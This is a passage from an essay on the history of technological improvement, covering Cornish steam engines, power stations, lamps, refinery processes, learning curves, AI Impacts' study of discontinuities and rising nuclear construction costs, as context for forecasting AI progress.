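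The figures for duty leave out many improvements to steam engines, including the ability to turn machinery as well as pump, and the use of high pressure to make an engine small enough to pull a train.

### Publishing the results

The Cornish engineers improved their engines largely by sharing information. When Watt's patent expired, the mine owners were content to stop paying for it, and they neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers tried to reverse the decline by publishing a monthly report on the design, operation and duty of each engine. They put Joel Lean, a respected colleague, in charge, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904. Engineers could see which designs performed best and copy them. Nuvolari calls this "collective invention", a term the economist Robert Allen had coined for the practice of rival firms freely sharing technical information and building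 on each other's designs.

Competitors do not usually share performance data, but those in Cornish mining did, and Nuvolari attributes this to how the industry worked. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired an engineer for one engine at a time, and a high published duty (the work an engine did per bushel of coal) helped him get the next job. Engineers could not predict from theory how a new design would perform, so they relied on the record of existing ones. Mine owners also favoured sharing because they remembered what they had paid Boulton and Watt to use Watt's patented engine.

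Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* shows that Cornish engineers took out 9.4% of British steam-engine patents up to 1812 but only 0.9% between 1813 and 1852, when their engines were the most efficient in the country. Arthur Woolf, who had patented a compound engine in 1804, tried to sell it to the mines for a share of the savings, but most mines waited until his patent expired in 1818. He didn't patent the better valve he invented in 1823.

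Duty rose much faster after 1811, but Lean's reports were only part of the reason. Trevithick's engine appeared in 1812, Watt's patent had expired, and the copper mines were expanding and buying new engines. Some of the early rise in the average probably came from repairing engines that the owners had neglected. Manchester's steam users set up a similar scheme in 1855, but it attracted few members. I think high-pressure steam made the new improvements possible and the reports helped engineers find them quickly. Returns diminished after about 1846, and average duty slowly declined when copper mining went into recession.

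The chip industry's roadmap also helped rival firms coordinate, but it set dates for future advances, while Lean published only how engines had already performed.

Scientific theory gave little help to either side in the argument over the Cornish engines. In 1838 G. H. Palmer used the accepted theory, which treated heat as a fluid called caloric, to calculate that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be wrong because they surpassed "the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". By Pole's figures, the best engines had passed that limit about 17 years earlier. Sadi Carnot had shown in 1824 that an engine's maximum efficiency depends on the temperatures it works between, but few engineers read him. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave thermodynamics a sound theoretical basis only around 1850, when the Cornish engine had nearly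 stopped improving. The transistor's inventors, by contrast, began with a theory of electrons in solids.

### From Pearl Street to the large power station

Electric power began well below the best efficiency that steam engines had reached. Thomas Edison's station on Pearl Street, New York, opened in 1882 and converted just 2.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool's *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. Forty years earlier, the best Cornish engines had been about five times as efficient at raising water. The comparison is a little unfair, because Edison's station also had to turn motion into electricity. Still, the power station's history is hard to reconcile with the claim in The Economist's *The AI boom* that all the key technical advances in electrification came before 1880.

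Pearl Street supplied direct current at low voltage, which could travel only about a mile before the losses became too expensive. The power a wire carries is voltage × current, while the power it loses as heat is current² × resistance. Raising the voltage tenfold therefore lets a tenth of the current carry the same power, with a hundredth of the loss. From the late 1880s, transformers made this practical by raising the voltage of alternating current for transmission and lowering it again for customers, so one large station could serve a whole city.

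The steam turbine made very large stations worth building. A piston has to stop and reverse at the end of each stroke, while steam in a turbine flows past rings of blades and turns the shaft continuously. In 1884 Charles Parsons built the first steam turbine to drive a generator. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, installed a turbine of 5 megawatts in 1905 and one of 208 megawatts in 1929. American utilities bought one of 1,300 megawatts in 1972. Larger equipment brought further savings because a pipe with three times the circumference carries nine times as much steam.

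Designers also used hotter steam at higher pressure. Yeh and Rubin (2007), in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*, report that the maximum rose from about 260 °C and 7 times atmospheric pressure in 1900 to about 593 °C and more than 270 times in the 1950s. Carnot's limit explains the benefit:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

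with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the cold side is at 30 °C, the increase in steam temperature raises the limit from 43% to 65%. Another hundred degrees or so would add only four points and require much more expensive metal.

The average American power station burning fossil fuel was about 4% efficient in 1900, according to Visualizing Energy's *Power plant efficiency since 1900*. The average was 24% in 1950, 32% in 1960, 32.5% in 1970 and 33% in 1980, calculated from the official heat rates (the fuel energy used to generate a kilowatt-hour) in the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010*. Efficiency therefore rose sixfold in the first half of the century and by almost a third in the 1950s, then barely improved. According to Yeh and Rubin, the best plants went from 8% in 1900 to 40% in 1960, when a station at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, set a record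 that American coal plants did not build on. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992), which covers almost all of the country's fossil-fuelled capacity, finds that fuel efficiency advanced rapidly only until the late 1960s.

Thermal efficiency was only part of what made electricity cheaper. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, found that the cost of generating a kilowatt-hour from coal fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, after inflation, and attributed 55% of the fall to efficiency. Another 26% came from running the plants more of the time, twice as much as came from cheaper construction. Early stations supplied mainly lamps, which people needed for a few hours a day, and the equipment stood idle for the rest. As customers bought motors and appliances, the same machinery produced more electricity.

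Why did efficiency level off? McNerney and colleagues put the thermodynamic limit of a typical modern design at about 46%, lower than Carnot's formula gives for the hottest steam, because the water takes in much of its heat at lower temperatures. The boiler, turbine and other equipment then lose about 30% of what remains:

0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32.

That is almost exactly where the American average settled. The components already worked well, so a big improvement would have needed hotter steam.

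Utilities had tried using hotter steam in plants like Eddystone, which had "supercritical" boilers that hold water at such high pressure that it turns to steam without boiling. Plants with these boilers made up 63% of new American coal capacity between 1970 and 1974, but the boilers broke down often, partly because of the sulphur and sodium in American coal. By the early 1980s utilities had almost stopped ordering them. The largest turbines also had problems, including distorted blades and faulty furnaces, and pollution controls used some of each plant's output.

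Physical limits still left some room for improvement. In Europe and Japan, where coal was more expensive, engineers kept working on supercritical boilers and reached efficiencies of 42 to 44% in the 1990s. American utilities stopped at the point where saving more fuel cost more than the fuel was worth.

A different type of plant, the combined-cycle plant, then restarted progress even in the United States. It burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The best ones are more than 60% efficient. According to EIA's *Natural gas-fired electricity conversion efficiency grows as coal remains stable*, US gas plants needed on average 7% less fuel for each kilowatt-hour in 2015 than in 2006, while coal plants needed 1% more.

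### New lamps for old

The electric lamp went through this kind of restart several times. Its efficiency is usually measured in lumens of visible light per watt of power. A candle gives only 0.2 or 0.3, and Edison's carbon filament gave a few. A hotter filament gives off more of its energy as visible light, so inventors looked for materials that could stand more heat. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Our Best Lamps Still Can’t Equal the Luminosity of the Sun*, Carl Auer von Welsbach's osmium filament reached 5.5 lumens per watt in 1898, tantalum reached 7 after 1901, and tungsten reached 10 about a decade later. Filling the bulb with nitrogen and argon, which slow the evaporation of the metal, raised this to 12. From 1934, coiling the filament took larger bulbs past 15.

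After that the filament lamp stopped improving. HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now* reports that William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, put the output of a filament bulb at 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990. Even at its highest practical temperature, a tungsten filament gives off most of its energy as invisible infrared. Fluorescent lamps avoided this limit by passing current through mercury vapour, and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) did so by producing light in a semiconductor. A household LED bulb now gives around 100 lumens per watt.

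Whether Edison's lamp counts as a discontinuity, a jump many years ahead of the earlier trend, depends on which gas lamp it is compared with. Nordhaus put an early gas lamp at about 0.25 lumens per watt, which makes the filament bulb a tenfold improvement. In IEEE Spectrum's account, gas lights had five or six times the efficacy of candles, and early carbon filaments were hardly better than gas lights. *Steam Revolution* (2024) recounts that the gas industry responded to Edison by improving its lamps with the mantle, a mesh that glows brightly in a flame, and makers of arc lamps enclosed their arcs in glass.

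Lumens per watt also leaves out the power station. At Pearl Street's efficiency of 2.5%, a bulb of 2.6 lumens per watt delivered

2.6 × 0.025 = 0.065

lumens for each watt of heat in the coal, which is less than a candle gives from its wax. Customers preferred it anyway, since it did not drip, smell or set fire to the curtains. By 1990 a filament bulb supplied by a 33%-efficient station delivered about 4.7, an improvement of about 70-fold, of which the station contributed 13-fold and the bulb a little over fivefold.

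The price of light, measured in hours of work, fell even further. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a 60-hour week of labour bought ten days of bright light from carbon filaments in 1900, more than five months from tungsten in 1920, and ten years in 1990. That is about a 365-fold increase in 90 years, far more than the bulb itself improved. Much of the difference came from cheaper electricity and higher wages, so this measure reflects progress in the whole economy as well as in the lamp.

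### Beside the chip

The table compares the best machines of each kind. Its yearly rates are compound averages.

| | Steam pumping engine | Coal-fired power station | Filament lamp | Transistor and chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years from first device to best-known form | 57 (Newcomen to Watt's patent) | 23 (Pearl Street to Insull's 5-megawatt turbine) | about 30 (carbon to tungsten) | 12 (point contact to MOSFET) |
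| Total improvement | 20-fold in duty, 1712–1844 | 16-fold in efficiency, 1882–1960 | 6-fold in lumens per watt, 1883–1934 | 90-million-fold in transistors per product, 1971–2024 |
| Average yearly rate | 2.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% | 41% |
| Later major inventions | 4: condenser, expansion, compounding, high pressure | 3: alternating current, turbine, supercritical boiler | 3: metal filament, gas filling, coiling | at least 5: junction transistor, planar process, integrated circuit, MOSFET, CMOS |
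| What ended the run | Diminishing returns, then a mining slump | Unreliable boilers and cheap coal | Heat lost as infrared | Clock speeds stalled when voltage stopped falling; transistor counts still rise |

A closer look would find more inventions, but all four technologies needed more than their founding invention. The founding device was also a poor guide to the form that succeeded. Newcomen's engine used atmospheric pressure to drive the piston, whereas Trevithick's used steam pressure. Similarly, the transistor of 1947 gave way to one that worked by the field effect. Each technology also reached a limit specific to one design. For example, a filament can't become much more efficient without melting, but LEDs avoid this limit because they don't use a filament.

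The chip improved exceptionally fast compared with steam engines and electric power. Efficiency is an unfair measure to compare with transistor counts, since no power station can convert more than 100% of its fuel's energy. Starting from 2.5% and improving by 41% a year, Edison's station would have passed that limit within eleven years. But the chip also improved faster on measures without such a limit. The largest turbines grew 260-fold between 1905 and 1972, or 8.7% a year, while transistor density, which excludes growth in chip size, rose by about 28% a year. Anyone who uses the chip to predict how fast a new technology will improve is generalising from the fastest of these cases.

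Part of the explanation is that, for decades, making transistors smaller also made them faster and cheaper. Hotter steam, by contrast, saved fuel but required stronger, more expensive metal, and the plants that used it broke down more often. Chipmakers could also learn faster, because a chip factory makes millions of transistors at a time and can measure the effect of a change within months. A power station lasts for decades, and Boulton and Watt put up only 49 pumping engines in Cornwall in 24 years.

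## How much progress comes from breakthroughs and how much from refinement?

The chip, the steam engine and the lamp all owe much of their improvement to refinement, but they are famous successes that anyone looking for examples of long improvement would choose. Around 1960 economists began to measure the contributions of breakthroughs and refinement directly, at first in single industries and later across dozens of technologies. In most of their results refinement contributes more, though its share depends on how the two are counted.

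### Oil refineries and rayon plants

The classic study is about gasoline. Crude oil contains heavy molecules that make poor motor fuel, and refiners "crack" them into lighter ones. In 1913 Standard Oil of Indiana opened the first commercially successful plant for cracking oil into gasoline, using a process developed by William Burton, one of its refinery managers. The process ran in batches, and workers had to shut down each still every day or so to clean it. In the early 1920s several firms introduced continuous processes, including one called Tube and Tank. The French inventor Eugène Houdry then added a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and his first commercial plant opened in 1936. Other oil companies, led by Standard Oil of New Jersey, looked for a process his patents didn't cover, and in 1942 they introduced Fluid Catalytic Cracking, in which the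 catalyst is a powder that flows like a liquid.

Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, divided the life of each refining process into two phases. The "alpha" phase runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, which typically took 13 years. The "beta" phase covers later improvements from larger units, advances borrowed from other industries, and the growing skill of the operators. He compared how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each process used at the start and end of its beta phase. He measured output in ton-miles of transport instead of gallons, presumably so that better gasoline would count as more output. The table converts his figures to an index in which Burton's first plant is 100.

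| Process and year | Labour | Fuel | Raw material | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton, first plant, 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Burton, after improvement, 1922 | 16 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Tube and Tank, first plant, 1922 | 22 | 44 | 65 | 53 |
| Tube and Tank, after improvement, 1938 | 8 | 31 | 38 | 29 |
| Houdry, start of beta phase, 1938 | 8 | 10 | 48 | 41 |
| Fluid, first plant, 1942 | 1.4 | 23 | 35 | 25 |
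| Fluid, partly improved, 1955 | 0.7 | 8 | 26 | 38 |

Enos concluded that improving a process generally saved more than replacing it with a better one. Burton's process used 56 man-hours of labour per 100,000 ton-miles in 1913 and nine in 1922. The first Tube and Tank plant, which was supposed to supersede it, needed twelve. New processes often used more of some inputs than mature ones at first, but refiners adopted them because they saved elsewhere or might save later. Fluid Catalytic Cracking was no more profitable than its rivals in 1942, according to *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology*, and owed its eventual success to fifty years of improvements, none as brilliant as the original idea.

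Improvements within a process account for about 70% of the labour saved between 1913 and 1955, 80% of the fuel and nearly all the raw material, by a rough calculation from Enos's figures that counts every halving of an input equally. For capital the share is about half, or roughly three-quarters after allowing for the rise in construction costs. These shares are probably a little low because Enos had no figures for a mature Houdry plant, so any improvement made to that process is counted as a gain from its successor.

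This result is strong but has limits. Enos chose only processes that succeeded, and he counted economies of scale as improvement, though a larger plant may need no new idea. His figures also begin with Burton's first plant, so they leave out the gain from being able to crack oil into gasoline at all. And they show when the savings arrived, not what would have happened without the inventions. Nobody could have refined the Fluid process before it was invented, and the older processes might have had little room left for improvement.

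Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) used thirty years of cost records from the rayon plants of DuPont, the chemical company, which gave him access to them. Rayon is an artificial fibre made from wood pulp. Treating economies of scale separately, Hollander found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the increase in productivity. Economists usually cite the book for its finding that, at most of the plants, many minor changes together cut costs by more than the few major ones. The plants were improving a fibre that already existed, so the study could hardly have given much credit to the original invention.

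Often only a specialist would notice a minor change. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, list some typical ones: a harder alloy in a machine, a cheaper material, a part redesigned to vibrate less, or a new sequence of operations that saves a steelworks from reheating its metal. Kline and Rosenberg also point out that electric power had one of the highest rates of productivity growth of any industry in the twentieth century without any sudden major change in its product or methods. This is fair for the period from 1900, but an account starting in 1880 would have to include the turbine and alternating current among the causes.

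### Macroinventions, trajectories and dominant designs

The economic historian Joel Mokyr offered an explanation for this pattern in his 1990 book *The Lever of Riches*. He distinguished macroinventions, which are radical ideas without clear precedent, from microinventions, the small steps that improve and adapt them. He argued that each depends on the other. Microinventions supply most of the gains in productivity, but their returns diminish unless a new macroinvention comes along, and a macroinvention is often useless until microinventions make it profitable. He also expected prices and profits to explain microinventions much better than macroinventions.

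Enos's study of refineries gives some support to this last prediction. Wages rose faster than the other costs of refining, and improvements to existing processes saved more labour than anything else. For new processes, however, Enos found little relationship between the inputs each one saved and price changes over the preceding decade. He concluded that technical possibilities probably determined which inputs were saved. Four processes in one industry are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the pattern holds more widely, forecasters can learn something about the direction of refinement from which inputs are expensive, and much less about the next breakthrough.

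In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi gave a different account, applying the idea of a paradigm from the history of science to engineering. Engineers within a paradigm share a view of which problems matter and which methods are worth trying, and their work produces a "technological trajectory", a path of improvement along a few dimensions. Dosi's theory predicts that progress will be cumulative and fairly regular while the paradigm lasts, and that engineers will neglect possibilities outside it. A passage quoted in Nintil's *Handbook of the Economics of Innovation* gives the example of microelectronics, in which chip density, speed and cost per bit all follow a single exponential path. Fairchild's engineers showed the neglect Dosi describes when they ignored Hoerni's proposal to leave the oxide on the wafer.

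In the 1970s, William Abernathy and James Utterback studied how competition between manufacturing firms changes as a product matures. At first, firms sell many incompatible versions and compete on what the product can do. Then one combination of features, the "dominant design", wins most of the market. After that, firms concentrate on making the same product more cheaply, inventions in the production process overtake those in the product, and many companies leave the industry. Henry Ford's Model T is the usual example. Ford could afford specialised machinery because he had stopped changing the car, but that machinery later made the car hard to change.

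The chip only partly fits this account. The MOSFET became the dominant design, but manufacturers later had to change its materials and shape, because cheaper production required changes to the product itself. The theory is also hard to apply in advance, because observers usually agree on a dominant design only after its rivals have gone, and until then a temporary leader looks much the same.

These theories all predict long stretches of refinement with occasional breakthroughs, but none predicts when the next breakthrough will come or how much gain to expect from it.

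### The learning curve

A cruder approach ignores inventions altogether and relates cost to experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a regular percentage each time the total number built doubled. The rule, known as the learning curve or Wright's law, is

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^(−*b*),

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast cost falls. Doubling cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). With *b* at about 0.32,

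2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.80,

so each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. Ten doublings bring the total to 1,024 units and the cost to 0.80^10, or about 11% of where it began.

Cumulative output doubles faster for a new product than for an old one. A factory that makes 1,000 units a year needs one year to go from a total of 1,000 units to 2,000, but sixteen years to go from 16,000 to 32,000. A product can therefore stop getting noticeably cheaper while still following its learning curve.

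The rate of cost improvement varies by industry. *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities* (Hess, 1985) reports rates of 5% to 40%, presumably for each doubling, with a norm of 20% to 30%. After ten doublings, a 5% rate brings the cost down to 60% of the original, while a 40% rate brings it below 1%. Hess also found that new kinds of process plant typically took four or five years to overcome basic performance problems.

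A learning curve can be very hard to distinguish from a trend like Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at a rate *g*, so that after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*gt*). Putting this into Wright's formula gives

cost ∝ (e^(*gt*))^(−*b*) = e^(−*bgt*),

which is a steady fall over time at a rate of *bg*. If output grows by 25% a year and *b* is 0.32, cost falls by about 7% a year. Somebody with only the cost figures would see a law about the calendar, and somebody who plotted the same costs against output would see a law about experience.

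The learning curve and the yearly trend give different predictions when growth changes. Imagine that this product's sales stop growing after decades at 25% a year. Its makers have by then produced about five times their current annual output, so ten more years at that output will triple the total. The learning curve predicts that the cost will fall 30% over the decade, while the yearly trend predicts 51%. Unfortunately, growth rarely stops this cleanly.

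Béla Nagy and colleagues tested the competing formulas in 2013 on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment. For each technology, they fitted every formula to the data up to an earlier date and compared its forecasts with what came next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close behind. The results were close because production of most of the technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and the two laws agree when that happens. The typical forecasting error grew by about 2.5% for each year ahead, small enough for the forecasts to be useful.

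This is good evidence that costs are often predictable without any knowledge of future inventions, but weaker evidence that making more of something causes it to get cheaper. Falling prices can also increase output by raising sales, and research spending may drive both trends. A government that subsidises production to lower a price needs the causal claim to be true, but an investor can forecast the price without it.

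Such a sample also favours technologies that kept improving, because a technology has to last long enough to leave a record. The American power industry kept gaining experience after 1960 while the efficiency of its stations barely changed, and nuclear plants in some countries became more expensive as builders completed more of them.

A learning curve, like any smooth record, cannot show how much progress came from breakthroughs. The cost of a transistor, for example, fell steadily through the introduction of the planar process, the integrated circuit and the MOSFET.

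### Looking for jumps

If much technological progress comes from breakthroughs, some of them should appear in the data as sudden jumps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, spent several years looking for such jumps in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in areas from bridge spans to particle accelerators.

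The group measured a discontinuity by how many years early the new level of performance arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group called a discontinuity large if it was above 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation.

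*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress. Many were jumps from sparse or erratic data, and only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, some of which affected more than one trend. The paper also discusses what may have caused each of them.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
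| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a century of pyramid-building |
| The ship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A new method replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed within weeks |
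| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Paris from 75 miles away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and vast spending |
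| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature at which materials superconduct | 140 | A new family of materials |

Several of these jumps came from steady improvement that did not show up in the chosen measure. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The first crossing therefore added sixteen years of progress in speed to the record at once. An observer who tracked the range of aeroplanes as well as the speed of ships could have seen the jump coming.

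Other jumps had more to do with money and motive than with invention. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. The demand it needed never appeared, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun gave up accuracy and explosive power for range, which engineers might have done earlier if anyone had wanted such a weapon.

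Whether progress looks sudden or gradual also depends on the measure. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts used a 140-character message, and by that measure the cable was a huge advance. The total amount of information that cables could carry across the Atlantic, however, grew smoothly. The atomic bomb was a huge advance in energy per kilogram but no clear advance in energy per dollar.

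On average, large and robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend. Among trends that had at least one, the average was 38%. The remaining 86% can't simply be credited to refinement, because a breakthrough can start slowly and leave no jump, as the MOSFET did. A jump can also happen without a breakthrough, as the Great Eastern shows. In superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, the breakthrough came before the jump. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), which greatly surprised theorists but was only a moderate advance on the record. The large jump came a year later, when others tried related materials and found one that superconducted at more than 90 kelvin.

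### How typical are the jumps?

AI Impacts found its trends by asking for suggestions and looking for technologies with a reputation for sudden progress, then chose measures on which they might have jumped. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large and robust discontinuity. Because of this selection, the group regards its figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. However, some of the records covered short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the count too low.

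Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also examined some of AI Impacts' cases, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, seemed big to him. He guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four in 50, or 8%. That is far below AI Impacts' 32%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sempere counted whole technologies, each of which offers many chances for a jump, while AI Impacts counted single measures. He also relied mostly on encyclopaedia articles and his own judgement, which led him to include printing, a case in which AI Impacts had found no clear jump.

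Printing and penicillin are among several famous inventions that did not produce the expected discontinuity. The real price of books in England fell sharply after the press arrived, but it had recently fallen by a similar amount when paper replaced parchment. Printing had a clearer effect on the growth in the number of books produced in western Europe, which had been doubling every 104 years and began to double every 43. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it was first used to treat. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely. The existing treatment also worked well if patients could bear it, and penicillin's great advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

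AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and drew many researchers into the field, was also less than ten years ahead of trend. But that trend was based on only two years of earlier contests, so the test could not have shown much.

AI Impacts looked for jumps in technological progress, and in almost half the trends it studied, it found none equal to even ten years of progress. A common objection is that with hindsight and a free choice of measure, someone can find a smooth curve through almost any event. That is less of a concern here, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps rather than trying to explain them away. The objection is partly right, though, since a laboratory's results can improve continuously and still surprise everyone outside it, just as an epidemic can grow smoothly and still harm a country whose government notices it late.

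The discontinuities were also unevenly spread. Sixteen of the trends described a single feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge or the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Trends that measured something closer to the purpose of the whole activity were generally smoother, perhaps because overall performance depends on many parts and improving one is rarely enough to raise it. Buyers can also insist on overall performance, whereas a single feature can rise sharply when somebody is willing to sacrifice everything else for it.

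Grace also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. The intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year before the argon flash, an explosive light source from the 1940s, and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. If the pattern is real, forecasters who see a jump should expect faster progress afterwards, which could matter more to them than the jump itself.

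Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method may also produce part of the pattern. When a trend turns steeply upwards, the first measurement afterwards is often many years ahead of the old trend, so it counts as a discontinuity even if there was no sudden jump. Progress also doesn't always speed up after a discontinuity. For example, after the great pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

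### Does improvement follow an S-curve?

The S-curve is a simpler account, in which progress starts slowly after a breakthrough, speeds up with refinement, and stops at a limit. Progress in steam pumping engines and filament lamps ended more or less this way. Managers have taken the curve as advice to watch for progress to level off, then move to the next technology before a competitor does.

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School tested this advice in 1992 on makers of disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic discs. He found that individual components followed S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different firms. Some companies abandoned an old type of recording head because they thought it had reached its limit, while others improved the same type much further. Those that switched early gained no clear advantage. Christensen suggested that expecting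 a limit could itself stop progress, because a firm that thinks a technology can't improve further will move its engineers to other work.

Among whole drives, by contrast, each new, smaller size initially stored less than the one before, so it looked inferior on a chart of capacity. But its first customers cared more about size, and sales to them paid for improvements until it could compete in the older market too. Capacity alone was therefore the wrong measure for a manager to follow.

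In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis compared 14 technologies in four markets, including lighting, computer printers and data storage. They argued that the evidence for S-curves was scattered and that some definitions were circular, because they used the shape of the curve to identify the stages of growth that were supposed to explain it. In their own data, technologies improved irregularly, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. The performance curves of some old and new technologies crossed several times and others never crossed, so a new technology did not reliably start out worse than the old one and overtake it once.

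A single product can improve in steps, while Nagy and colleagues found smooth cost trends. Much of the difference probably comes from looking at single products in one case and whole industries in the other. One type of lamp or printer may not improve for years while its makers wait for a new material or design. An industry contains many products and components that improve at different times, so their average moves more steadily than any one of them. Cost also responds to small savings that a measure such as brightness or resolution does not record. The aggregate trend is therefore a safer guide for forecasters than the record of one product, although it doesn't show which product will improve next.

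Even where an S-curve does describe the whole history, its ceiling is hard to see from below. The usual formula for such a curve, the logistic, makes the growth rate depend on how much room remains:

growth rate = *k* × (1 − current level ÷ ceiling).

Suppose *k* is 35% a year. When performance is at 1% of the ceiling, growth is 34.65%, which no one could distinguish from 35% in real data. At 10% of the ceiling, growth is still 31.5%, even though only a tenfold improvement remains, which would take less than eight years at the original pace. The only sign of the ceiling is a slowdown of three and a half percentage points, and two or three bad years could easily produce the same dip in a technology with no ceiling in sight. By the time growth has fallen to half its original rate, performance is at half the ceiling and can double only once more.

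Physical theory can sometimes give the upper limit directly, as Carnot's formula does for heat engines. But the calculated limit can be wrong if the theory or its assumptions are wrong, as Palmer's was for the steam engine. Physicists had a much better theory of superconductors by 1957 and took it to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

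## Which promising inventions stalled, and why?

The superconductors discovered in 1986 and 1987 worked at temperatures above the limit physicists had derived from their best theory. Almost forty years later, they carry very little of the world's electricity, and forecasters seldom mention them alongside steam, electric power and the transistor.

People remember the transistor, steam and electricity because they succeeded, so these examples can't show how often promising inventions succeed. Suppose twelve inventions had looked equally promising in their first ten years, and three of them went on to transform the economy. Somebody looking for precedents a century later would think of only those three and find a success rate of 100%, when the true rate was 25%. The transistor, steam and electricity all improved for decades, and they are still good evidence of how long improvement lasts once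 a technology has succeeded, but they can't be used to estimate AI's chance of succeeding.

The choice of which successful technologies to compare with AI also matters. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, observes that commentators on AI have relied heavily on electrification, and he calls for giving equal weight to other episodes, such as the productivity boom from information technology that faded early.

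Estimating a base rate from a list of failures would be just as misleading as estimating it from a list of successes. For a fair estimate, somebody would have had to list the promising inventions before anyone knew how they would turn out. Failures are still useful for checking whether the successful inventions had anything that the failed ones lacked.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a technology that became more expensive with experience. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined the "overnight" cost of 107 American plants, which is the cost of building them without the interest on the money borrowed. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of a plant rose by about 115%. Three doublings at that rate multiply the cost by

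2.15³ ≈ 10.

Planners usually assume that each doubling of nuclear capacity will cut costs by between 1% and 10%. An average across all plants could hide learning within each design, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built in quantity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules multiplied during those years, and builders often had to redo finished work because the design had changed.

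France had better conditions. A single state-owned utility built 58 reactors there in standard series, starting from a proven American design, and met almost no effective public opposition. Yet *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012) reports that construction costs rose from about 4,900 francs per kilowatt for the first series to 8,400 for the fifth and at least 11,000 for the last, in 1998 money. Reactors in the last series took 126 months to build, twice as long as those in the first. Running costs stayed flat. Grubler blames the move to larger reactors and the replacement of the American design with French ones, and thinks safety improvements played only a small part. His earlier paper, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls the rise in construction costs "negative learning by doing".

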